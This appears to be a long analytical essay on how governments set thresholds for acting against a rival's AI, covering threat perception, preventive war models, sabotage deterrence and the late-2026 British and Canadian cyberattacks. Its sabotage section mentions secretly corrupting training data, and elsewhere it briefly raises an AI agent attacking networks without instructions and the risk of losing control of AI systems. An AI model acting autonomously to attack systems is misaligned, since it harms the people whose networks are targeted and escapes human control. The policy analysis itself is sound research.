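Schuett and colleagues asked AI specialists what kinds of threshold they wanted, but not how a rival's progress would change their answers. A fair test would give all officials the same account of the present and future, but give two groups different accounts of the past. Everyone would read that their country's developers are one year ahead of a rival's. Half would also read that the lead had recently been two years, and the other half that the two countries had recently been level.

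The officials would then see a series of possible rival models, from slightly better than today's to far better, and identify their threshold, the point at which they would stop tolerating the models and take a risky countermeasure. Prospect theory predicts a lower threshold among officials who remember the two-year lead. If officials only calculated risks, the two groups would have the same threshold, provided they expected the same things to happen next. Their expectations might differ, because officials who remember the longer lead have seen it halve and could think it likely to vanish. Researchers would therefore have to give both groups the same forecast, then ask what odds they had in mind and how much they valued being ahead.

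If officials reacted as strongly as the members of parliament did to the disease problem, about 25 people in each half would usually be enough to detect the effect. An effect half as large would need about 100 in each. Some officials should decide alone and others in groups that mix ministries. One version should leave out the certain loss, since that is where the reflection effect did worst in 2020. Asking the same people again six months later would show whether they had got used to the smaller lead, the point on which Jervis and Levy disagree with Kőszegi and Rabin.

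Researchers could also study real thresholds by recording each government's reference point in advance and tracking its own estimates of risk over time. Cases in which only the reference point or only the estimates changed would be the informative ones. If a government tightened a threshold after a rival overtook its country, but its estimates of AI's dangers and benefits had not changed, the decision would be hard to explain as a response to calculated risk. Prospect theory would add little to the explanation if the threshold followed those estimates regardless of what the rival did.

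## Do insecure states object sooner to a rival's gains?

Insecure states seem to object sooner to a rival's gains. The American hacking models that worried China's minister of state security could presumably break into British systems too, but British officials do not treat the United States as the danger. It is less clear whether insecure states also act sooner, because a state needs some strength to act.

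### Capability and intention

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer described threat perception as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. Suppose a new hacking model raises a rival's capability from 4 to 6 on some scale. A state that puts the rival's hostile intent at 0.1 sees the threat rise from 0.4 to 0.6, while a state that puts it at 0.8 sees a rise from 3.2 to 4.8. If both object once the threat reaches 4, only the second will object to the new model.

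Stephen Walt developed the idea in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), which lists four things that make a state threatening: its overall power, its nearness, its ability to attack and its apparent aggressiveness. This helps explain why Western Europe sided with the United States in the Cold War, even though the United States was the stronger superpower.

Officials can count a rival's missiles but must infer its intentions. Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that officials fit new evidence to their existing beliefs, so a government that expects hostility tends to find it in ambiguous acts. *Threat Perception in International Relations* (Janice Gross Stein, 2013) reviewed evidence that fear and other emotions also affect these judgements. Leaders tend to blame a rival's hostile acts on its character and their own on circumstances. A state's baseline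 insecurity therefore probably affects its estimate of a rival's intentions more than its estimate of the rival's capabilities.

With AI, even capability involves guesswork. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capability like planes or missiles. Tests of it are also imprecise, so two governments may disagree about both factors in the product.

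Estimates of intent can also change quickly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes how British officials changed their minds about Germany. After Hitler annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan of the Foreign Office thought this might or might not be the first step in an expansion eastwards. Days before war broke out in 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted land in the east. Germany had also become stronger, but the main change was in what British officials thought it wanted.

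### Iran and South Korea

Enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel can each produce material for a power station or a bomb. In the early 2000s, George W. Bush's administration condemned such work in Iran while supporting sensitive nuclear work in South Korea.

The administration even applied technical terms differently in the two cases. Enrichment is narrowly defined as raising the share of the uranium isotope needed for a chain reaction. But when Iran agreed to suspend activities related to enrichment, Washington argued for a much broader reading of what Iran had to stop. Reprocessing has a broad definition, which can cover many ways of recovering plutonium from used fuel. South Korea wanted to develop one called pyroprocessing, which leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements. The administration chose a narrow reading that allowed it to help, and some officials said that pyroprocessing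 was not reprocessing, though by 2011 an American official was saying that it was.

In 2004, South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council, whereas it referred Iran's case in 2006.

The two countries' capabilities were similar in kind but not in scale. Iran had hidden a large programme for years and was building an industrial plant, while South Korea's experiments were small. South Korea was also an ally that needed American consent to reprocess fuel of American origin. So part of the difference in treatment reflects how much material each country could make and how much control Washington had. But Washington's view of the two countries' intentions better explains why it would stretch one definition and shrink another,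 since a difference in scale gives no reason to do that.

If a government's AI threshold uses terms such as "state of the art" or "national security risk" without defining them exactly, the government can likewise apply them strictly to a rival's model and loosely to a friend's. The prediction that it would do so is an inference from the nuclear case.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and so can frighten them even when it means no harm. They respond with protective steps, which the first state may read as proof of hostility. Jervis thought this security dilemma was at its worst when attackers had the advantage and nobody could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

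Hacking models clearly meet the second condition. An American utility with early access to a model can use it to find weaknesses in its own network, and the same search of a Chinese utility's network would reveal ways to break in. Even purely defensive use could worry Beijing, because China is less able to retaliate in kind once American networks are harder to attack. Whether AI also gives attackers the advantage is still disputed.

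An insecure state is more likely to start this cycle and less likely to accept an innocent explanation from the other side. Better information about motives might not fully solve the problem, because states may come into conflict even when each knows exactly what the other wants.

### When a stronger rival cannot be trusted to keep a deal

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there is nearly always some bargain that both would prefer. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that one reason they may fail to reach it is that neither can trust the other to keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and with no sheriff in town, neither can believe the other's promise not to.

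A shift in power creates the same problem over time. A rising state can promise to share influence fairly in ten years, and may mean it. But by then it will be able to demand more, and no court can hold it to its word. A declining state that foresees this may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

A simple model shows when it would. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war with probability p now, or p − D in the second period. A single war settles who gets the prize from then on, and it costs the declining state c whenever it takes place. The state's choices are worth:

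Fighting now: 2p − c

Waiting, at best: 1 + (p − D) − c

If the state waits, it can get at most the whole prize, 1, in the first period. In the second period, its stronger rival will offer only what the state could get by fighting, p − D − c. Because c reduces the state's payoff equally whether it fights now or waits, it cancels out, and the state fights now if D is greater than 1 − p.

A state with a 70 percent chance of winning will fight if that chance is about to fall by 40 points, because fighting is worth 1.4 − c and waiting at most 1.3 − c. If the chance is about to fall by only 20 points, waiting could be worth as much as 1.5 − c. Peace is then possible, but the rising state would have to give up at least 90 percent of the first period's prize.

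| Chance of winning now | Fall that leads the state to fight |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | More than 10 points |
| 70 percent | More than 30 points |
| 60 percent | More than 40 points |
| 50 percent or less | None |

A state with an even chance of winning or worse never fights, because its chance would have to fall by more than its current value, which is impossible. The cost of war matters only when it is high enough that the declining state would not fight later. In the first example, the state would stop preferring war once the cost passed 0.4.

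In this model, strong states in decline are the quickest to act. Research on perception predicts roughly the opposite. A state that has fought its neighbour three times and might lose a fourth war should see danger in the neighbour's new weapon before a powerful, secure state does.

Part of this conflict comes from the model having only two periods. By giving up the first period's prize, the rising state hands over half of everything there is to divide, which is more than enough to satisfy a weak state. If the future is long, one period's prize buys very little. Powell works through a version with no final period, in which war destroys a fixed share d of the prize. If the states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining state fights when

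D × (1 − d) > d

Whether the state fights no longer depends on its present strength, only on how destructive the war would be and how far and how fast power is shifting. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the state will fight to avoid a fall of more than 25 percentage points in its chance of winning, whether that chance starts at 70 percent or 40 percent. If war would destroy half the prize or more, no shift is large enough to justify it.

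The rational account therefore conflicts less with perception research than the two-period model suggests. The two agree even more closely in *Hedging for Better Bets*, which models a declining state that is unsure what the rising state wants. The declining state can adopt limited containment, short of war. This gives a hostile rising state less reason to pretend to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In this model, preventive war is rational only if the declining state knows that the rising state's goals conflict with its own. Even a large shift in power need not lead to war between states whose goals are compatible.

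### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have often had to decide whether to stop a rival's nuclear programme by force, which makes these programmes the best available test of the two accounts. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It found that states were more likely to attack if they believed the other state might use nuclear weapons or otherwise act aggressively.

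A history of violent conflict between the two states had a large effect (estimate 2.845, standard error 1.006), and other researchers later reproduced these figures from the original data. The estimate is nearly three times its standard error, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but the range of plausible sizes is wide, as one would expect with so few attacks.

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann illustrates the statistics by comparing Israel's responses to Iraq and Algeria. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, after the two countries had fought in 1948 and 1973. It never attacked Algeria, which may also have wanted nuclear weapons and was one of the last governments to consider normal relations with Israel. An Algerian bomb would have ended Israel's regional nuclear monopoly, as an Iraqi one would have. But Israeli officials felt less threatened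 by Algeria because the two countries had never fought a major war with each other.

Every state without nuclear weapons that suffered such an attack was undemocratic, even though democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India had also considered or built a bomb. Attackers may have thought autocrats more likely to use nuclear weapons, or may have been on worse terms with them. States that develop nuclear capacity under former rebels also become targets in military disputes more often than similar states under other leaders.

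These findings favour perception research, but military strength also matters. As Fuhrmann notes, Zambia may have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s, but it could hardly have destroyed the facilities on its own. Israel, the best-known attacker, was both insecure and militarily strong, so its raids are consistent with both accounts. Iran and Iraq fit the two-period model less well because they bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, when neither had a clear advantage. But they were already at war, so one more raid added little to the losses each already faced.

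Peacetime attacks are rarer. Good Authority, a political science website, counted only two after 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and, in 2007, on Syria. It also suggested that Israel might see Iran as less of an existential threat because the two had never fought a direct war. Israel and Iran then attacked each other directly in 2024, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The order of events fits the finding about violent conflict, though Iran's programme had also advanced in the meantime.

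Researchers disagree somewhat about whether fear of the consequences deters states from attacking. Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation does. But in Fuhrmann's case histories, the United States decided against bombing Chinese facilities in the 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994 partly because of the likely military consequences, and India called off a raid on Pakistan in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. Both findings could hold if insecurity determines which states consider an attack and the expected consequences determine which of them carry it out. A dataset that counts attacks states considered but abandoned, as well as those they carried out, would then understate how much the consequences matter.

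Secrecy can make a state act too early. Debs and Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than economic growth, so a state can choose whether to cause one. If its rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming and peace holds. If they cannot, the state may be tempted to arm in secret, and its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence. They apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, in which a very strong state attacked a weak one over weapons that did not exist. That war could not have been predicted from insecurity alone, unless insecurity includes the fear that American leaders felt after the attacks of September 2001.

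### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

No government is publicly known to have attacked a data centre to stop a rival from building a more capable model, so the nuclear record can only suggest what might happen with AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that states would carry out such attacks. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

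Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's attempt at superintelligence because a rival that controls the system could dominate everyone else, and one that loses control of it would put everyone in danger. They conclude that other states will sabotage such a project before it is complete, and that a government that expects this will not start one. They think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

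A state could escalate in steps. It would begin by spying on the rival's developers, then might secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If this did not work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles. Moving the data centre underground would offer limited protection, because construction could take three to five times as long and insiders could still sabotage the project.

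Under MAIM, a project is at risk if any capable rival considers it too dangerous. The most nervous state with the means to act would therefore set the effective threshold for everyone. A developer could satisfy Washington, London and Brussels and still lose its data centre because officials in Beijing were more worried.

Sabotage does less damage than war, which should make states readier to use it. By Powell's condition, roughly, if an attack destroyed 5 percent of what the two sides had to divide, a state would attack to avoid a fall of just over 5 points in its chances of winning. If the attack started a war that destroyed 40 percent, the fall would have to be about 67 points. But the condition assumes that force settles the matter for good. Sabotage might delay a model by only a few months, after which the rival would have better security and a reason to retaliate.

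Rendall and colleagues collect several other doubts. Cyberattacks might not be able to stop a large AI programme. Missiles could destroy data centres, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and either government might accept such a risk if it saw the other's AI improving itself rapidly.

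A threat of sabotage also works only if states can tell which projects warrant it. Debs and Monteiro's argument, applied to AI, implies that the threat will deter visible projects and tempt states to hide the rest. Satellites can spot a giant data centre but not a better training method running inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend inspections, clear communication about how a conflict would escalate, and data centres far from cities. Without such measures, a frightened state might attack a data centre used only for something harmless, such as running a chatbot.

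Hendrycks and colleagues are among the researchers who consider preventive attacks over AI most likely. Burdette and Demelash of the RAND Corporation argue in a working paper that such attacks are much less likely. The nuclear record supports a middle position, that governments often consider sabotage but nuclear powers seldom carry it out against each other. In 1969, for example, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities but did not.

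### Reassuring a rival

A leading state could try to make its rivals less afraid. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy another country's independence, even if it were able to.

A country that gained overwhelming power would have little to fear from breaking its earlier promises, since other states could no longer punish it. Its aims might also change, because new leaders come to office and power changes the people who hold it. Spending a lot of money to show good faith would not help much, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would be willing to spend the same amount. It would have even more to gain than a sincere government from avoiding an attack while it was still vulnerable.

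Patell and Guest see more promise in penalties that depend on what the United States does later. For example, it could give others valuable assets to hold and get them back only if it kept its word. Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. But a rival would find this hard to verify, and nobody can yet make a model follow such rules reliably.

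Reassuring a rival is easier than it sounds, because rivals are uncertain about much more than American intentions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese officials see a 40 percent chance that AI could ever give one country overwhelming power. If it could, they see a 50 percent chance that the United States would get there first, and then a 50 percent chance that it would use the power to end China's independence. The overall chance of disaster is then 10 percent. If diplomacy and binding rules cut the last of the three figures to 25 percent, the overall chance falls to 5 percent. Officials who would risk war at 8 percent but not at 5 no longer have a reason to attack, even though they still do not trust the United States. Partial reassurance can therefore be worth having.

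Disbelief in superintelligence may also keep the peace for a while. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction because they have no experience of it. That would make preventive war less likely, but it would also lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of their own systems. The peace may also be unstable. If one dramatic result convinced officials who had ignored the danger for years, they would experience the rival's progress as a single large loss, which is the kind that provokes the most risk-taking according to prospect theory.

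### Strict with rivals, lenient at home

Insecurity can make a government stricter about a rival's AI and more lenient about its own. Suppose a government expects to suffer harm F if a rival gains a decisive lead. A countermeasure, such as sabotage or an export ban, would prevent that harm but do the government harm K. The government will take the countermeasure if the chance that the rival's project produces such a lead is greater than K/F.

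The government must also decide how much risk to accept from its own most advanced project. If the project lowers the rival's chance of a decisive lead by q, and losing control of it would cause harm L, the government will accept a chance of losing control up to qF/L. With K at 4, L at 100 and q at 40 percent, the results are:

| | Secure state (F = 5) | Insecure state (F = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rival's decisive lead at which it acts | 80 percent | 10 percent |
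| Chance of losing control of its own AI that it accepts | 2 percent | 16 percent |

The two governments agree about how the technology works and how bad a loss of control would be. They differ only in how much each fears its rival. That difference is enough to lower the insecure state's threshold for acting against a foreign project and raise its threshold for restraining its own. It would act against the foreign project on slight evidence while running a much greater risk itself.

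Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials who find it unacceptable to fall behind might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of their own AI. They contrast such officials with the physicist Arthur Compton, who was willing to go ahead with the first atomic test only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, so the Americans were no longer racing it to the bomb.

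The split is not inevitable, because a government that thinks its own project is likely to go wrong has a reason to be strict at home, however much it fears its rivals. The split also depends on what the government is insecure about. A government that fears unrest among its own citizens may restrict domestic AI more tightly, at least where AI could spread dissent.

### The United States, China and Britain

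American leaders speak as if their country is strong but could lose its lead. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claims that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is leading China and will keep leading. If the winner takes everything, F in the example above is very large, so these statements imply a low threshold for China and a high one for the United States. A country that promises to win also cannot easily convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear.

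American conduct only partly fits this. The US government has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chip sales to China, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips there under certain conditions. A government that expected the winner to take everything would be unlikely to sell its rival chips it could use to win. Commercial interests, or doubts about the race, must also influence US policy.

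In public, China takes the position of a state trying to avoid exclusion. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' AI development. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that this story comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Any secret Chinese plans would not appear in public statements.

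Chen Yixin's warning about American AI models that can hack is the clearest sign of Chinese insecurity. He didn't threaten retaliation, as one would expect from a state that feels endangered but would probably lose a confrontation. At home, China promotes AI development, as the split predicts, but because it fears disorder, it regulates chatbots' answers more strictly than the United States does.

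Britain is further behind the United States in AI than China is, but its government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) presents the gap mainly as an economic problem and recommends that the country make AI as well as buy it. The AI Security Institute tests American models with their developers' cooperation. Even Narayan's claim of a British ban on superintelligence included no limit on what the United States might build. If capability alone determined how threatened governments feel, Britain would be at least as alarmed as China.

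The contrast with China is good evidence that intentions matter, but Britain and China differ in other ways. Britain relies on American intelligence and military support, so it has reasons to keep quiet about an American danger even if officials see one. It also has little power to stop an American project. Perception research predicts that if British officials came to doubt American intentions, they would start objecting to models they now accept, even if the models had not changed.

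## What changes when a government cannot tell who acted, or why?

After a cyberattack, a government may not know who was responsible, whereas British officials know which country's models they would have to worry about if they stopped trusting the United States. Not knowing who attacked can lead a government to set a stricter threshold, because a state that cannot identify attackers has a reason to stop its rivals from acquiring the means to attack. It can also delay a response, because officials do not know whom to punish.

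Attribution covers three questions: who carried out an act, whether they used AI, and what they intended. The question of intent includes whether a rival is building a system for attack or defence. Answering one question often leaves the other two open.

Investigators try to find out who was responsible for a cyberattack by comparing the attackers' code, servers, working hours and targets with those in earlier attacks, and by using information from spies and intercepted messages. Attackers can fake some of these clues. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted code that resembled North Korean work, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. AI may make the work harder, since code written by a model need not show a programmer's habits and an AI agent can work at any hour.

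It is sometimes easier to establish whether the attackers used AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases, and that it believed a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The company could see the activity in its usage records. A developer has no such records when hackers run an open model on their own computers. If an AI agent attacks a network without instructions from anyone, investigators may identify its operator and still find no one who intended the attack.

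### When the threat of punishment works

In the simplest account of deterrence, punishment deters an attacker if

chance of being identified × penalty > gain from the attack

If an attacker would gain 10 and the penalty is 40, the chance of identifying the attacker must exceed 25 percent to deter the attack. This assumes that the victim always punishes an attacker it has identified. If it punishes only half of those it identifies, the chance must exceed 50 percent. Doubling the penalty to 80 would bring the required chance back down to 25 percent, but attackers may not believe a threat that is far out of proportion to the harm.

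*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender with more than one suspect. Each potential attacker decides whether to attack. The defender sees evidence that may point to the wrong attacker or may fail to show that an attack happened. It then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom, and wants to hit only the guilty.

When there are several suspects, a state deciding whether to attack also has to consider that it might be punished for someone else's attack. Suppose its chance of being punished is 35 percent if it attacks and 15 percent if it does nothing. Attacking raises that chance by only 20 percentage points. With a penalty of 40, this adds 8 to the expected penalty, which is less than the gain of 10, so the state attacks. Under the simple formula, the expected penalty would be 14 and the state would not attack.

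Aggression by one state also makes others bolder. Suppose countries A and B have each launched half of past attacks, and the evidence points to the right one 80 percent of the time. When it points to B, B is guilty with 80 percent probability. If A becomes more aggressive and launches four of every five attacks, evidence pointing to B is right only half the time, because the other half of those cases are A's attacks with misleading clues. A defender that wants to be 70 percent sure will then stop retaliating against B, and B can attack more freely. If AI allows more groups to mount serious attacks, it may weaken deterrence against old suspects as well as add new ones, though this is an inference from the model.

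Better evidence usually strengthens deterrence, but Baliga and colleagues show that it can have the opposite effect. Suppose a defender retaliates when it is at least 70 percent sure who attacked, and a certain kind of clue makes it 75 percent sure. A new forensic method then splits these cases into two equal groups, leaving the defender 95 percent sure in one and 55 percent sure in the other. The defender now retaliates in only half of the cases, so attackers have less to fear. Detecting more attacks can also weaken deterrence if the extra ones are hard to trace.

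The defender does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy. But it should not promise to retaliate more after every kind of evidence, because a state that expects punishment even when it is innocent has less reason to hold back.

### From harmful use to possession

A government that can deter attacks can set its threshold at harmful use, letting a rival own a powerful hacking model while threatening to punish an attack. If deterrence fails, the government has to choose between suffering attacks and preventing the rival from having the model.

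Suppose the attacker with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40 is a rival. The victim would lose 30 from an attack, or 12 from export controls that kept the model out of the rival's hands. If the victim can identify attackers 40 percent of the time, the expected penalty is 16, so the rival does not attack and the controls would be a waste. If the identification rate falls to 20 percent, the expected penalty is 8 and the rival attacks. The victim would then rather lose 12 from controls than 30 from an attack. Its threshold has moved from use of the model to possession of it, although neither the model's capability nor the rival's hostility has increased.

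American restrictions on AI chips are a line of this kind, since they limit what Chinese buyers may own as well as what they do with it. Difficulty telling who acted, or why, is at most part of the reason for these restrictions, because officials also want to protect the American lead.

A government can also set its threshold at the transfer of a dangerous capability. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President George W. Bush warned that the United States would hold it fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to others. Scientists can sometimes trace nuclear material to its source by its composition. A similar threat about AI models capable of hacking would be harder to enforce, because a state can hand over a copy of a model, keep the original and deny having shared it.

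Possession can be as hard to establish as guilt, because a finished model fits on a few storage drives. A government that moves its threshold to possession therefore needs inspectors or spies, and may act on guesses about what a rival has. The threshold also loses its purpose once anyone can download an equally capable open model.

### The attacks on Britain and Canada

In late November 2026, two governments announced attacks that they thought had involved AI, and neither could say who was responsible.

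On the evening of Thursday 26 November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected unusual activity on its systems. The DWP pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other British ministry. It took several online services offline as a precaution, including those for pensions, Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit) and Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit). Its first statement, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026), mentioned only a "cyber incident". On Saturday the department confirmed a deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access (Pylas, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, 2026).

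The shutdown cut off 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants from their online accounts, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). The DWP said it was still making regular payments, although some claimants reported late or missing ones (Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026)). It put 600 extra staff on its phone lines. Universal Credit came back online on 2 December, six days after the attack, while pensions and Personal Independence Payment stayed offline (Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*). The next day, *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) reported that access might still be intermittent, and that the DWP had promised claimants they would not lose money over anything the shutdown had prevented them from doing.

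The department's own precaution therefore caused most of the known disruption. Officials said they had found no evidence that the attackers took personal data, though some of the affected systems held it.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham discussed the attack with a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026), he first inferred from the "speed and nature" of the activity that the attackers had used AI tools, then said later in the same answer that the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street was more careful, writing in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that investigations were continuing and that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools. The work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, told the Commons that the department believed the attack was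 malicious and AI-enabled.

The government has not named a suspect or the agency that judged AI to be involved. It has not said whether AI helped human hackers or ran the attack by itself. On 2 December, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was unknown whether a state was behind the attack. No group had claimed responsibility when ThreatRoundup published *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026).

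Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its own on 25 November, the day before the British attack. The attackers had entered NEXCOL, the online system that exporters use to apply for permits to sell military and other sensitive goods abroad. The ministry took the system offline and restored it on 28 November. In Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026), the minister, Anita Anand, said officials had found the breach after detecting wider activity on government networks that "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools. That activity had gone on for several weeks.

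On 1 December, Anand said the cyberattack had affected roughly 125,000 documents and 4,600 people and organisations (Caruso-Moro and Niari, 2026, *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack*). Neither she nor the government's chief information officer explained why they suspected AI (ThreatRoundup, 2026, *Hackers Got Into Canada’s Military Export Permit System*).

| | Britain | Canada |
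|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did they use AI? | "Confirmed" by the prime minister, "suggested" according to his office | "Appears" so |
| What did they want? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Known loss of data | None found so far | About 125,000 documents |

The choice of target does not reveal the attackers' purpose. Permit files could interest a foreign intelligence service that wants to know who is buying Canadian weapons, but also criminals who want to blackmail the companies. The two attacks came within days of each other, but that is not good evidence that the same people carried them out.

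### How far to trust the claim about AI

Critics of the two governments make two complaints. One is that neither government has shown its evidence, as KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) notes. The other is that the focus on AI distracts from poor security. The Whip Line (2026), in *AI attacks on government are exploiting weaknesses that should have been eliminated*, blames careless practice and old government equipment. The Whip Line is a partisan newsletter, and it could not have known which weakness the attackers used, because nobody has published how they got into the DWP.

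Still, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, had made a similar point about attacks in general. Shortly before this one, it stressed that AI-assisted hackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that organisations needed to get the basics right. In January, the government had admitted that its approach to its own cybersecurity had failed and that it would miss its 2030 target for protecting public bodies against known weaknesses. Ministers with that record have a reason to prefer to attribute the attack to a powerful new tool. Their claim therefore calls for caution, though this does not show that it is false.

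Speed alone is weak evidence of AI. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-copying program that used no AI, infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. How much an official should infer from speed depends on how common AI-assisted attacks are. Suppose 80 percent of AI-assisted attacks and 30 percent of other attacks look unusually fast. A fast attack then has a 23 percent chance of being AI-assisted if one attack in ten uses AI, and a 73 percent chance if half do.

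The NCSC's wider reports support Burnham's inference that AI was involved. The centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (ThreatRoundup's *UK’s Benefits Department Pulls Online Services After Cyber Incident* (2026)). Burnham said that November had brought more of them than the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This support is weaker if analysts classify attacks as AI-assisted because they are fast, since the count would then rest on the same inference as Burnham's. Investigators may have better evidence that they are keeping secret. Judging by the public evidence, AI probably played some part in the British attack, but "suggested" is a fairer word than "confirming".

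The attackers could have both used AI and exploited old weaknesses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) describes many of the techniques and weaknesses as well known, but says that AI helps attackers find and use them sooner. For example, a ministry that takes 14 days to repair a newly published flaw would be safe if hackers needed 30 days to exploit it. If AI cut that to three days, the same repair time would leave the ministry exposed for 11 days.

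A government that overlooks one of these causes may change the wrong rule. If it blames only AI, it may tighten its threshold for new models but leave the flaws in its equipment open to attackers who already have older models. If it blames only its old equipment, it may miss that each new model leaves less time for repairs. Faster repairs work whoever the attacker is and whether or not they use AI.

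### Reading a rival's intentions

A government that knows who built a system can still misread its purpose. People tend to explain others' conduct by their character and to underrate the pressures on them. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Jones and Harris had American students read essays for and against Fidel Castro. The students thought that those who wrote the favourable essays liked Castro more than the other writers did, even when they knew that the writers had not been free to choose a side.

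People judge themselves more generously than they judge others, because they know what pressures they are under. American officials can see chip controls as forced on them by China's military plans, while Chinese officials see an attempt to hold their country back. If China then rushes to build its own chips, its officials may think the controls left them no choice, while American officials see ambition. Applying this pattern to AI is an inference, but officials on both sides have good reason to recognise it.

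The actor-observer asymmetry is less general than psychologists once thought. *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (Malle, 2006) pooled 173 studies and found almost no overall difference between how people explain their own behaviour and other people's. The difference appeared for bad events and tended to reverse for good ones. States that feel threatened by a rival's conduct see it as a bad event, so one would expect the bias between states in such cases.

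A government that cannot tell why a rival acted may misjudge the rival's intent, which could shift its threshold a long way. Singer's formula calculates threat by multiplying capability by intent. A government that objects when the threat reaches 4 will object at a capability of 10 if it puts the rival's hostility at 0.4. If it misreads the rival and puts hostility at 0.8, it will object at a capability of 5.

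People within the same government also judge intentions by different evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo compared leaders with intelligence services, using British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid information, especially personal impressions of their opponents. Neville Chamberlain left his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan rightly came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev, partly through their meetings. Intelligence services paid most attention to the other side's military forces, which they had the staff and expertise to count.

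Yarhi-Milo's findings don't fit well with theories in which governments judge intentions mainly by actions a hostile state would avoid, such as giving up weapons. The findings cover only three historical relationships, and leaders sometimes saw the same vivid event differently. But if the pattern holds for AI, an intelligence service would judge a rival's intentions by its chips and data centres, which are much the same whether the rival wants to cure diseases or break into power stations. A president would rely more on how the rival's president behaved at the last summit. The president and the intelligence service could then recommend different thresholds for the same programme.

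Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective-Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. In both countries, they found the reasoning behind the security dilemma, with people failing to see how threatening their own side's defensive actions look to the other. A common remedy is to ask people to imagine the other side's point of view. The study found that scholars had overstated the benefits of doing this, and that it could backfire when people felt the other side threatened their identity or goals. For example, an American who tries to think like a Chinese official may conclude that the official really does want to displace the United States.

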